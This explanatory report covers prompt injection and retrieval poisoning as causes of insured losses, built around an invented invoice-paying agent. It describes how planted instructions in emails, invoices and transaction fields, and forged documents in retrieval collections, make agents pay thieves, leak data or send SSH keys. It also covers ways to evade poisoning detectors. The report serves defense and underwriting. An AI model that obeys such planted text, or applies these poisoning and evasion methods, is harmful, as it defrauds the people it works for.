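# Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning as causes of insured losses from AI agents

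## What are prompt injection and retrieval poisoning, and what counts as an insured loss?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will receive, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, its operator's instructions. Retrieval poisoning is a related attack in which the attacker adds or alters documents in a collection that an AI system consults, so that the system answers or acts wrongly. When language models only wrote text for people to read, the usual result was a bad answer. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and bank accounts, so the attacks can also cause financial losses that someone may try to recover from an insurer.

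People in computer security and insurance then have to understand each other, but they use some of the same words with different meanings. "Trigger", for example, means something different to an engineer than to a claims adjuster.

### An agent that pays invoices

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes in text and generates more. On its own, it can't send an email or transfer money. Its context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the model developer Anthropic, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the contents of a model's context. System instructions are the standing directions that a developer puts ahead of everything else.

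A language model acts through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a search function or an email client. To use a tool, the model produces a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result, known as the tool output, to the context as more text. An AI agent repeats this process. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had once collected 211 competing definitions, settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

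Insurers tend to care more about the consequences than about the loop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that sells AI insurance, defines agentic AI as systems that take consequential actions "with limited or no human oversight". An assistant that waits for an employee's approval before every action is an agent under Willison's definition but arguably not under the report's, and that difference could lead to a legal dispute after a loss.

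Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler uses an AI agent in its accounts department. Each morning an employee asks it to process the new invoices. The agent reads the attachments in the shared mailbox, looks up each supplier's file in the company's document collection, and schedules payments through the bank. The lookup uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a collection and gives them to the model to work from.

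By the time the agent schedules a payment, its context holds the developer's instructions, the employee's request, a supplier file, and an invoice that a stranger wrote, all as text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the underlying weakness to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

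In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's own user. For example, a customer might type instructions into the wholesaler's sales chatbot to override the developer's rules on discounts. That customer is the user but not the policyholder. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system reads later. Someone might email the wholesaler an invoice containing instructions for any AI system that processes it to direct payments to a new account. The employee who asked the agent for the morning's invoices did nothing unusual, and NIST notes that in many cases the user is the one harmed. The attacker needs no password, only a way to alter something the agent will read, so anyone who knows the accounts department's email address could attempt this.

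In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a document in the collection that the agent searches. For example, a forged letter in the supplier files might give new bank details for a real supplier. The letter doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the false details are enough. The agent looks up the supplier's account number and pays the account it finds, as it was designed to do. If the letter contains no instruction, searching the files for suspicious commands won't reveal it. The attack works only if the retrieval system ranks the forgery high enough to fetch it.

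Reference works classify retrieval poisoning differently. NIST treats the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, while Trout and colleagues group a corrupted retrieval collection with corrupted training data under data poisoning. The distinction matters little to an engineer, but it could decide a claim if a policy covered "prompt injection" and excluded "data poisoning" without defining either. For that reason, retrieval poisoning is better kept as a separate term.

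The wholesaler could lose the same money in other ways, and an adjuster would have to tell them apart:

- **Poisoning of training data.** The attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns, before the wholesaler ever uses it. The fault then sits in the model and travels to every company that uses that model. A forged supplier letter affects only the systems that consult it, and deleting the letter mostly cures the problem. Mostly, because some agents keep notes outside the context and read them back in later, a technique that Anthropic recommends for long tasks, and a false account number could survive there.
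- **The user's own misuse.** An accounts clerk who tells the agent to pay the clerk's personal account is stealing from an employer with a new tool. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request so as to get around a model's safeguards, also belongs here, though NIST counts it among direct prompting attacks and the border with direct injection is blurry.
- **Plain model error.** The agent reads $4,100 as $41,000, or produces an account number that appears in no document at all. Specialists call the invented number a hallucination. There is no attacker, and nobody to pursue for the money except perhaps a vendor.

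One widely used definition, from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, does not make these distinctions. It counts as prompt injection any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (LLM stands for large language model). Under this definition, an honest supplier's clumsily worded covering note to the wholesaler's agent could count as prompt injection. That is reasonable for a developer, who has to fix the problem either way, but awkward for an insurer whose policy wording requires an attack.

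The same list includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. This is better understood as a condition that increases the losses from other causes. If the wholesaler's agent could draft payments but not release them, a forged letter or a misread decimal point would produce only an incorrect draft, which someone could catch before any money was sent.

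### Where the names came from

According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the earliest known report of the attack was on 3 May 2022, when the company Preamble privately told OpenAI about what it called "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the request to translate it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the current name, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

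Willison took the term "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately too, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture. More than three years later, Rijo still finds no such separation in language models.

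In those early examples, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. It introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for these attacks and gave the first systematic account of them, with demonstrations against Bing's chatbot, code-completion software and applications built by the researchers. It sorted the possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Most of these could lead to insurance claims, but the paper showed what an attacker could do and did not report any actual victims.

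The term "prompt injection" acquired its broader meaning gradually. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description stayed close to jailbreaking. By 2025, the description covered direct and indirect forms and included examples with RAG. Prompt injection ranked first again in the August 2026 edition, for which OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents.

OWASP concedes, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that prompt injection would fall outside the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. Its explanation is that security teams fight the attack hard, so fewer successful cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers found the attack unprofitable, or if victims mistook successful attacks for ordinary model errors. For an insurer, practitioners' opinion is a poor substitute for a record of claims, though it is a decent guide to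 where to spend a security budget.

### What an insurer counts as a loss

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. A peril is a cause of loss, such as fire or theft, that the policy names, covers or excludes. An exclusion is a clause that removes a peril or a type of loss from coverage. The coverage trigger is the event that must occur, as the policy defines it, before the insurer pays. In liability insurance, the trigger is often a demand against the policyholder.

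An engineer would call the text in the doctored invoice the trigger, but no insurer pays for planted text as such. If the wholesaler's agent acts on the invoice and the bank then rejects the payment, the attack has succeeded but there is no loss, except perhaps the cost of investigating. The loss results from the agent's action, and its forms roughly match NIST's categories of attacker goals. An attack on integrity makes the system do the attacker's work, such as sending money to the wrong account. An attack on privacy leaks the customer list. An attack on availability disables the agent, which might leave the wholesaler unable to pay anyone for two days.

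Money lost from the wholesaler's own account is a first-party loss, as is income lost while its systems are down. If customers sue because their details leaked, the wholesaler's debt to them is a third-party loss, and liability insurance typically covers the legal defence as well as the damages. A single planted sentence can cause both kinds of loss. Willison points out that only human staff can be held accountable, so customers have to sue a company or a person rather than the agent.

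The limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, usually for a whole year. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss. A retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder covers before the insurer pays. A deductible works in much the same way, but Trout and colleagues explain that a self-insured retention, unlike a deductible, does not count toward the limit.

In an example with invented figures, a forged letter in the supplier files leads the wholesaler's agent to send a thief five payments of $80,000, or $400,000 in all. The policy has a limit of $2 million, a sublimit of $100,000 for each loss caused by fraudulent payment instructions, and a retention of $25,000 per loss.

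| How the policy treats the five payments | Wholesaler's retention | Insurer pays | Wholesaler bears in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss, sublimit applies | $25,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Five losses, sublimit applies to each | $125,000 | $275,000 | $125,000 |
| One loss, no sublimit | $25,000 | $375,000 | $25,000 |

Every row describes the same theft, but the rows differ in whether one forged letter counts as one loss or five, and in whether the sublimit applies. These figures seem to support Trout and colleagues' recommendation that insurers consider specifying what makes several losses count as one.

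All of this assumes that the policy covers the loss. Cover is affirmative when an insurer has expressly agreed to insure a named AI-related loss. An older policy that neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes the loss creates silent AI exposure. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' present exposure to AI agents is silent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the wholesaler's case. A cyber policy may require unauthorised access to a computer system, and it is unclear whether prompt injection qualifies, because the thief never logged in and the agent that made the payments had every permission it used.

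Insurers also prefer some kinds of loss to others, whatever the policy wording. They want losses to be accidental, measurable and independent of one another; Leung and colleagues use a longer, formal list of six criteria. A loss is accidental if the policyholder didn't intend it. An injected payment therefore qualifies, as a burglary does, because the wholesaler neither wanted nor arranged it, even though the thief acted on purpose. A loss is measurable if someone can establish its time, amount and cause, and the insurer can estimate the chance of it happening. A bank statement shows the amount of a stolen payment to the cent, but the loss from six months of decisions based on a quietly altered price file would be much harder to value.

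Insurance depends on policyholders' losses being independent. If a thousand wholesalers buy fire cover, a few warehouses burn in a given year and the premiums from the rest pay for them. But if a thousand wholesalers use agents that run on the same model, all of them might be vulnerable to the same planted text. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. This concentration creates what insurers call accumulation, the risk that many policyholders suffer losses from one common cause. A shared model doesn't by itself guarantee shared losses, because an attacker still has to get text in front of each agent, and some agents will have no power to make payments.

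To recover anything, the wholesaler needs planted text to have caused the agent's action, that action to have caused harm, and the harm to support a claim under the policy. The agent may ignore the text, the bank may stop the payment, or the loss may fall outside the policy wording. Even when the harm is real, the wholesaler may lack evidence of the planted text. It can have a bank statement showing that $400,000 went to a stranger but no copy of what the agent read before it paid.

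## How can text that an agent reads make it act against its owner?

An indirect prompt injection can cause a financial loss only if four steps succeed. Someone must place text where an AI agent will read it, the agent must fetch the text, the model must treat it as an instruction, and a tool must carry out that instruction.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type as its user would. OpenAI had trained a second language model to search for attacks on this agent, and that model put an email containing instructions in a test user's inbox. Later, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office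 reply. OpenAI then used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent's model.

### From a stranger's text to an action

The attacker needs somewhere to put text that the agent will read. If the wholesaler's agent read only files that its own staff had created, a stranger would have to get past the staff first. OpenAI lists email, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page among the possible places. Some people are already trying this outside the laboratory. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October 2026, another security company, Barracuda, found fraudulent emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI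 Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Both companies found planted text, which is only the start of an attack.

Planted text can sit in a mailbox for months without effect until an agent retrieves it, usually while handling an ordinary request. OpenAI therefore advises users to give agents specific tasks rather than broad permission to go through their email and do whatever seems necessary.

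The text also has to get through the software that prepares a page for the model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions, most of them invisible to a human visitor. When Saxton asked an assistant about the bins, four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days. The software had kept the words but ignored the styling that hid some of them. One home-made page is too small a test to give a reliable rate, but the mechanism is general, so an employee who opens a page to see what the agent read may see a different text.

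Next, the model has to treat the text as something to act on. A harmless experiment in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Howard gave two current AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. One version of the file contained an extra problem that wasn't visible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

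An agent has to take some direction from the documents it handles. A wholesaler's agent needs an invoice to know how much to pay and by when, so a rule to ignore everything in invoices would make the agent useless. The wholesaler wants the agent to accept the amount and the due date from the invoice but not, say, a new policy on approvals. People in an accounts department make that distinction without much thought.

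OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the prompt injection attacks the company knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused. It adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. To stop such an attack, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the background needed to recognise it.

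Finally, the agent must have a tool that can carry out the planted instruction, permission to use it, and no check that would block the action. An agent that can't make payments can't follow an instruction to pay a stranger. In terms OpenAI borrows from conventional software security, an attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

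The usual safeguard is to ask for the user's approval before a purchase or an outgoing email, but this offers less protection than it seems to. In an Anthropic study that Willison (2026) discusses in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, 1,053 paid developers each worked through a session that included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figure to support letting software make such approvals automatically. Paid testers may also take less care than an accounts clerk handling an employer's money. Even so, an insurer that gives a discount for "human approval" should probably ask how many approvals each person handles in a day.

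### The missing boundary between instructions and data

The comparison with SQL injection suggests a better remedy than any of these checks. That remedy is the parameterised query, in which the database receives the command and the user's data separately. If a customer types a database command into the name field of the wholesaler's order search, the database looks for a customer with that name. No wording gets around this, because the command is already fixed.

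David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no built-in separation between commands and information. A model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. The whole context forms one sequence, and the prediction process reserves no part of it for either kind of text.

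Developers put labels into the sequence to mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent these labels internally. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifier to text that was written like a user's but labelled as tool output. For one model, it gave "user" a probability of about 88% and "tool output" about 9%.

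The model's internal activity depended more on how the text sounded than on where it came from. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues studied models from 2025, and later ones may separate the roles more clearly. But their result explains how a model can receive a correctly labelled web page and still follow instructions in it.

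Prompt injection and SQL injection both work because software mixes trusted and untrusted text, but the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. David C worries that experienced web developers will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and mistakenly believe they have found one. The article instead compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that has some authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. The wholesaler's agent is allowed to make payments and the stranger isn't, so the stranger gets the agent to pay. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that their owners can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

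Others who work on the problem mostly agree. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends labels and warnings as good practice but finds that they "do not create a hard security boundary". OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The survey does list several lines of research that might yet produce a real separation, including external programs that decide which content may authorise an action. In August 2026, Anthropic also published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for that product but wants more independent confirmation. The result is very good, but it covers only the attacks that the evaluators tried, whereas a parameterised query's protection doesn't depend on what the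 attacker types.

An insurer can ask on an application form whether a company uses parameterised queries, and can check the answer. A company that does use them has almost no risk of SQL injection. No question about a language model can give an insurer similar assurance about prompt injection. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected, and became rare once better defaults spread. Companies are now connecting agents to their systems in the same unprotected way, but a better default for agents may never arrive.

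### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, the alternative is to limit what an agent can do after obeying it. The best-known guide to setting those limits is the lethal trifecta, which Willison (2025) defined in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents that attack but leaves other kinds of harm possible.

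| Element removed | What this prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Theft of confidential records through the agent | Payments, deletions and false messages, if the agent has tools for them |
| Untrusted content | Instructions from outsiders reaching the model | Instructions from insiders or from a trusted sender's hijacked account; ordinary model errors |
| External communication | Delivery of stolen data to the attacker | Misleading answers, altered or deleted records, and payments if the payment tool stays connected |

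The wholesaler could keep its customer list away from the accounts agent, and probably should, since the agent doesn't need it to pay suppliers. Removing untrusted content would be much harder, because the agent's job is to read invoices that come from outside the company. The agent could accept invoices only from known suppliers, but those sent by a thief who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through.

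That leaves external communication, which Willison considers by far the easiest element to restrict. Vendors usually respond to a reported attack by closing the route the data took. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for users at particular risk. OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect the behaviour and accuracy of an answer.

Developers can also easily overlook a route through which data can leak. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but researchers showed that opening such a message could leak data to an outsider. In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in the rules on which web pages Claude could visit. A researcher had used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed it.

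A bigger problem for insurers is that the trifecta explains only data theft. Willison acknowledged in November 2025, in an entry collected in the series *Prompt injection* (2025), that agents with tools face other and "even nastier" risks. An agent can delete the wholesaler's order records without sending data to anyone, or pay a thief without reading any confidential files. A control that monitors outgoing data would not catch the payment, because the company loses money rather than data.

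Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to cover this. It says an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record or a bank balance.

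Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". An agent with only those two properties can still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

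The reply works, but most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as "sensitive". The wholesaler's bank connection obviously does, so its agent has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision, even if it holds no confidential files and can't send data out. The same agent might have passed under the original trifecta. Leung and colleagues treat the trifecta as a design weakness that calls for controls before coverage. That is sensible advice about stolen data, but an underwriter who checked only for the trifecta would approve some agents that can empty a bank account.

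### The two-cent transfer to bunq

A test on a bank's AI assistant shows how little access an attacker needs. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe it in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, published in April by Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. Bunq is an online bank with more than 20 million customers, and the assistant in its app answers questions about their accounts. Blue41 found a weakness in a controlled demonstration and worked with the bank on a fix, and no customer lost money.

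To carry out the attack, the testers only had to send €0.02 to an account and write instructions in the transfer's description field. The payer fills in this field and the recipient's bank stores it, so a stranger can put text in the bank's records through an ordinary transfer. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, the software fetched the records, including this transfer, and placed them in the model's context. The model followed the instructions and produced a phishing message that looked like a legitimate request from the bank to log in again.

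The message would have been far more convincing than a phishing email because it appeared in the assistant's ordinary replies inside the bank's own app. Such a message could also refer to the customer's real transactions. Bunq already had filters against prompt injection, but they failed because the description didn't look malicious on its own. It became dangerous only when the assistant fetched it and used it to answer.

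In this test, the assistant displayed a harmful answer but moved no money. A theft would have required the customer to believe the answer and act on it, which makes a loss less likely than the demonstration might suggest. The test still shows that a read-only assistant, which cannot make payments, can be used in a fraud. Vissers and Van hamme point out that the risk grows as an assistant gains access to tools and account operations.

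The remedies Blue41 discussed with the bank, bunq, included withholding unneeded transaction fields from the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers, and watching for unusual output. The two companies then checked that the bank's measures had resolved the vulnerability. Most of these remedies concern the software around the model. For example, if a question about last month's spending doesn't require the description field, the simplest protection is to leave that field out of the model's input.

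### What fixes the size of a loss

The same planted sentence could cause losses ranging from nothing to several million dollars, depending first on the agent's permissions. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the wholesaler, this means asking what a thief could do at a computer in the accounts department. The article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's information should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's invoice could then do only what the stranger could, which at most companies is to submit an invoice.

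Spending limits cap the loss when an agent's permissions are too broad. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some customers will certainly deceive them. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a model that has been tricked into making a payment may also be tricked into exceeding its limit.

Whether a loss can be reversed matters as much as its size. The wholesaler can restore deleted order records if it has a recent backup, and its bank may be able to recall a transfer if the wholesaler asks quickly. A cryptocurrency payment is usually final. So is a leak, because the wholesaler can't ensure that every copy of a stolen customer list is deleted.

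The longer an attack goes undetected, the larger the loss can become. In the earlier example, the agent makes five payments of $80,000 to a thief. If it makes one each week, it will have made all five by the time the real supplier complains on day 30 that it hasn't been paid, and the wholesaler will have lost $400,000. If the bank manages to recall only the last payment, the loss is $320,000. The loss would have been $80,000 if an employee had phoned the supplier in the first week to confirm the new bank details. A ceiling of $150,000 a month on payments to any one supplier would also have limited it to $80,000, by blocking the second payment.

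Better records can shorten the delay. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools. An attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may give a warning before any attack succeeds. Blue41 adds that a compromised assistant often behaves in visibly different ways, such as inserting links to outside websites or leaving out information it would normally show. Both suggestions depend on somebody looking at the logs. If nobody does, an unpaid supplier will still eventually raise the alarm about a diverted payment, but the wholesaler may not learn that its customer list was stolen until its customers find out.

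## How does a poisoned document collection lead to a harmful action?

A forged letter in the wholesaler's supplier files can redirect a payment only if the retrieval software selects it and the agent then relies on it. The likelihood of each step depends heavily on what else the collection contains.

### How retrieval ranks passages

As Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confundo*, the software cuts each document into shorter passages, called chunks, and builds an index entry for each one before anyone asks a question. The entry may contain word counts or an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the passage's meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a list of numbers too and compares it with every passage.

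Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as an arrow. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies the numbers in the same position in each vector and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the software gives the model the k passages with the highest scores, where k is set by the operator.

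Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a simple meaning. A toy version needs only three, which measure how much a text concerns Harlow Timber (an invented supplier), bank details, and anything else. The question "Which account does Harlow Timber use?" gets the vector (1, 1, 0).

| Passage in the wholesaler's files | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's supplier record, with its account number | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 |
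| Office note on how to check a change of bank details | (1, 2, 2) | 0.71 |
| Harlow's delivery terms | (2, 0, 1) | 0.63 |
| Another supplier's bank details | (0, 2, 2) | 0.50 |
| Staff holiday policy | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

If k is 2, the model receives Harlow's record and the office note. Suppose someone adds a forged letter announcing a new account for Harlow. The letter concerns the same things as the genuine record, so it might also score 0.94. The model would then receive the record and the forgery but not the note about checking changes, which would fall to third place. This could happen even if the forger didn't know the note existed.

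The score measures relevance, not truth, and a wrong account number for Harlow is as relevant to the question as the right one.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this weakness, sets two conditions for a planted passage. The passage must be among the top k retrieved for the attacker's chosen question, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, but they tested models from about 2023, so their figures are best treated as historical.

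Researchers tested a poisoning attack on three public collections, each holding between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia or the web. For each collection, they picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five passages per question to plant that answer. They assumed the attacker could not read the collection or query the model. Even when the attacker also had no access to the retrieval software, a system running Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three collections.

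The paper's comparison tests show that the software has to fetch a passage and the passage has to sway the model toward a false answer. On the Wikipedia-based collection with the 97% result, text that was always fetched but contained no false answer succeeded 3% of the time, and text built to sway the model but never fetched succeeded 2% of the time.

The high success rates partly reflect the test's set-up. The system fetched five passages per question and the researchers had planted five, so the model usually received only planted text. When they increased the number of passages fetched, genuine ones were included and the success rate fell. The attack also only produced wrong answers to quiz questions, which caused no financial loss. But if an agent looks up an account number and then pays it, a wrong answer can easily lead to a wrong payment.

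### Tests on more realistic collections

Researchers have since tested such attacks under conditions closer to a working system, where the older methods do much worse. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks, then added more correct passages to the collections. In its set-up, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 62% of questions from one standard collection, but on only 11% after the additions. A lie about a well-documented subject is less likely to succeed because the collection also contains many true statements about it. The wholesaler would get little of this protection, because a supplier's bank details may appear in only one record.

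Ordinary document processing also hinders attackers. Hu and colleagues found that splitting documents into chunks can break up a planted passage and weaken it, and that slightly rewording the question can halve an attack's success rate. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that reads the top retrieved passages more closely and reorders them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which adding a reranker cut the PoisonedRAG method's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%.

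These obstacles mostly stop attackers who haven't prepared for them. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) criticize many earlier experiments for skipping retrieval and putting the malicious text straight into the model's context. When they searched 11 standard collections with natural questions, the software never fetched ordinary planted text. After they tuned the text to match a particular question, the software fetched it nearly every time. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. Hu's and Yang's teams also built stronger attacks that overcame much of the obstacles' effect, and the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one planted passage per question.

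Chang and colleagues also tested agents with tools. A user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and the mailbox held many genuine messages about it. In over 80% of trials, a single planted email made a group of cooperating agents send out the user's SSH keys, the files that give access to remote computers. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, but a search can still lead to an action in the same way.

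An insurer would struggle to turn all this into one success rate. A generic text added to a large collection will probably achieve nothing, but an attacker who can guess the question has much better odds. An accounts agent's questions are easy to guess because it probably looks up each supplier's bank details in nearly the same words every time. The protection that Hu and colleagues found in varied wording would therefore hardly apply.

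### False facts and planted instructions

A company can screen documents for poisoning before they reach the model, but many screening tools look for instructions and struggle to detect even those. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested released detectors on the kind of text that agents' tools return. One detector gave its highest danger score to a routine message confirming a password change. At their default settings, general-purpose detectors caught many planted instructions but also flagged a fifth of harmless outputs. When false alarms were limited to 1%, they missed almost every planted instruction.

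A forged letter with a wrong account number contains nothing that such a detector looks for. Similarly, in the reranker tests, adding a reranker cut the success rate of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of plain false statements only from 37.0% to 27.6%. Those tests used a small, older model, and the false statements succeeded less often to begin with. Still, a control that stops nearly all planted instructions may leave most of the risk from planted false statements.

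Other filters try to recognise poisoned passages whether or not they contain instructions. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, suspected that many of these filters had learned to spot how researchers build test material. The PoisonedRAG software copies the target question into every planted passage, and real documents seldom contain such a copy. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copy and changed nothing else, one published filter missed 76% of planted passages, up from 19%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages with the question copied in. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the filter blocked harmless documents at the setting its makers would use. An underwriter who hears that a product detects 99% of poisoned documents should ask whether the test passages contained the target question and how often the product, at its normal setting,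 blocks harmless documents.

*RAGShield* (2026) studies altered numbers in government documents, a problem close to the wholesaler's. Defences that rely on embeddings miss such changes, probably because an embedding mostly reflects what a passage is about, and changing a few digits doesn't change the subject. RAGShield instead extracts each figure and checks it as a separate claim. The wholesaler could similarly compare every account number in its files with a list that can't be altered through the agent's document collection.

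Asking the agent to double-check offers limited protection. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents tool outputs that contained wrong facts but no instructions. In one example, a tool reported the right revenue figure for the wrong store. Across 118 tasks, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. Running the task again helped a good deal when only the first output was wrong. When later outputs could also be wrong, some agents checked and still adopted the false answer. If the wholesaler's agent looks up Harlow's account a second time, it will search the same files and may well find the same forgery.

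False information can also change what an agent does without giving it a wrong fact to repeat. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), false reference notes led AI security agents to dismiss real software flaws or pursue ones that didn't exist. In a test case from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent must flag invoices whose bank details don't match the supplier's record, but a planted note says that reviewers have already traced certain mismatches to a bank migration and that the agent may close them. The note combines a false fact with an instruction, and it reads like any other office procedure.

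### Who can write to the collection

If the collection draws on the public web, almost anyone can add text to it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Customers may be able to add text through support requests, reviews and uploaded forms, if the company includes these in its searchable files. Suppliers send price lists, certificates and letters, which the company has good reason to keep.

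Recording where each document came from protects much less against insiders and business partners than against strangers. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which deals with collections that take in new documents all day, assumes that an attacker may control a source the company has already approved. A document from that source can have a valid record of origin and still be malicious. RAGShield similarly notes that an employee with valid credentials can change a figure and sign the altered document, which will then pass a signature check. Zou and colleagues also mention insiders as possible attackers on a company's private collection. For an insurer, a dishonest employee may raise different coverage questions from an outside thief, even if both plant the same document.

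An agent can also add to the material it later reads by saving notes to its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

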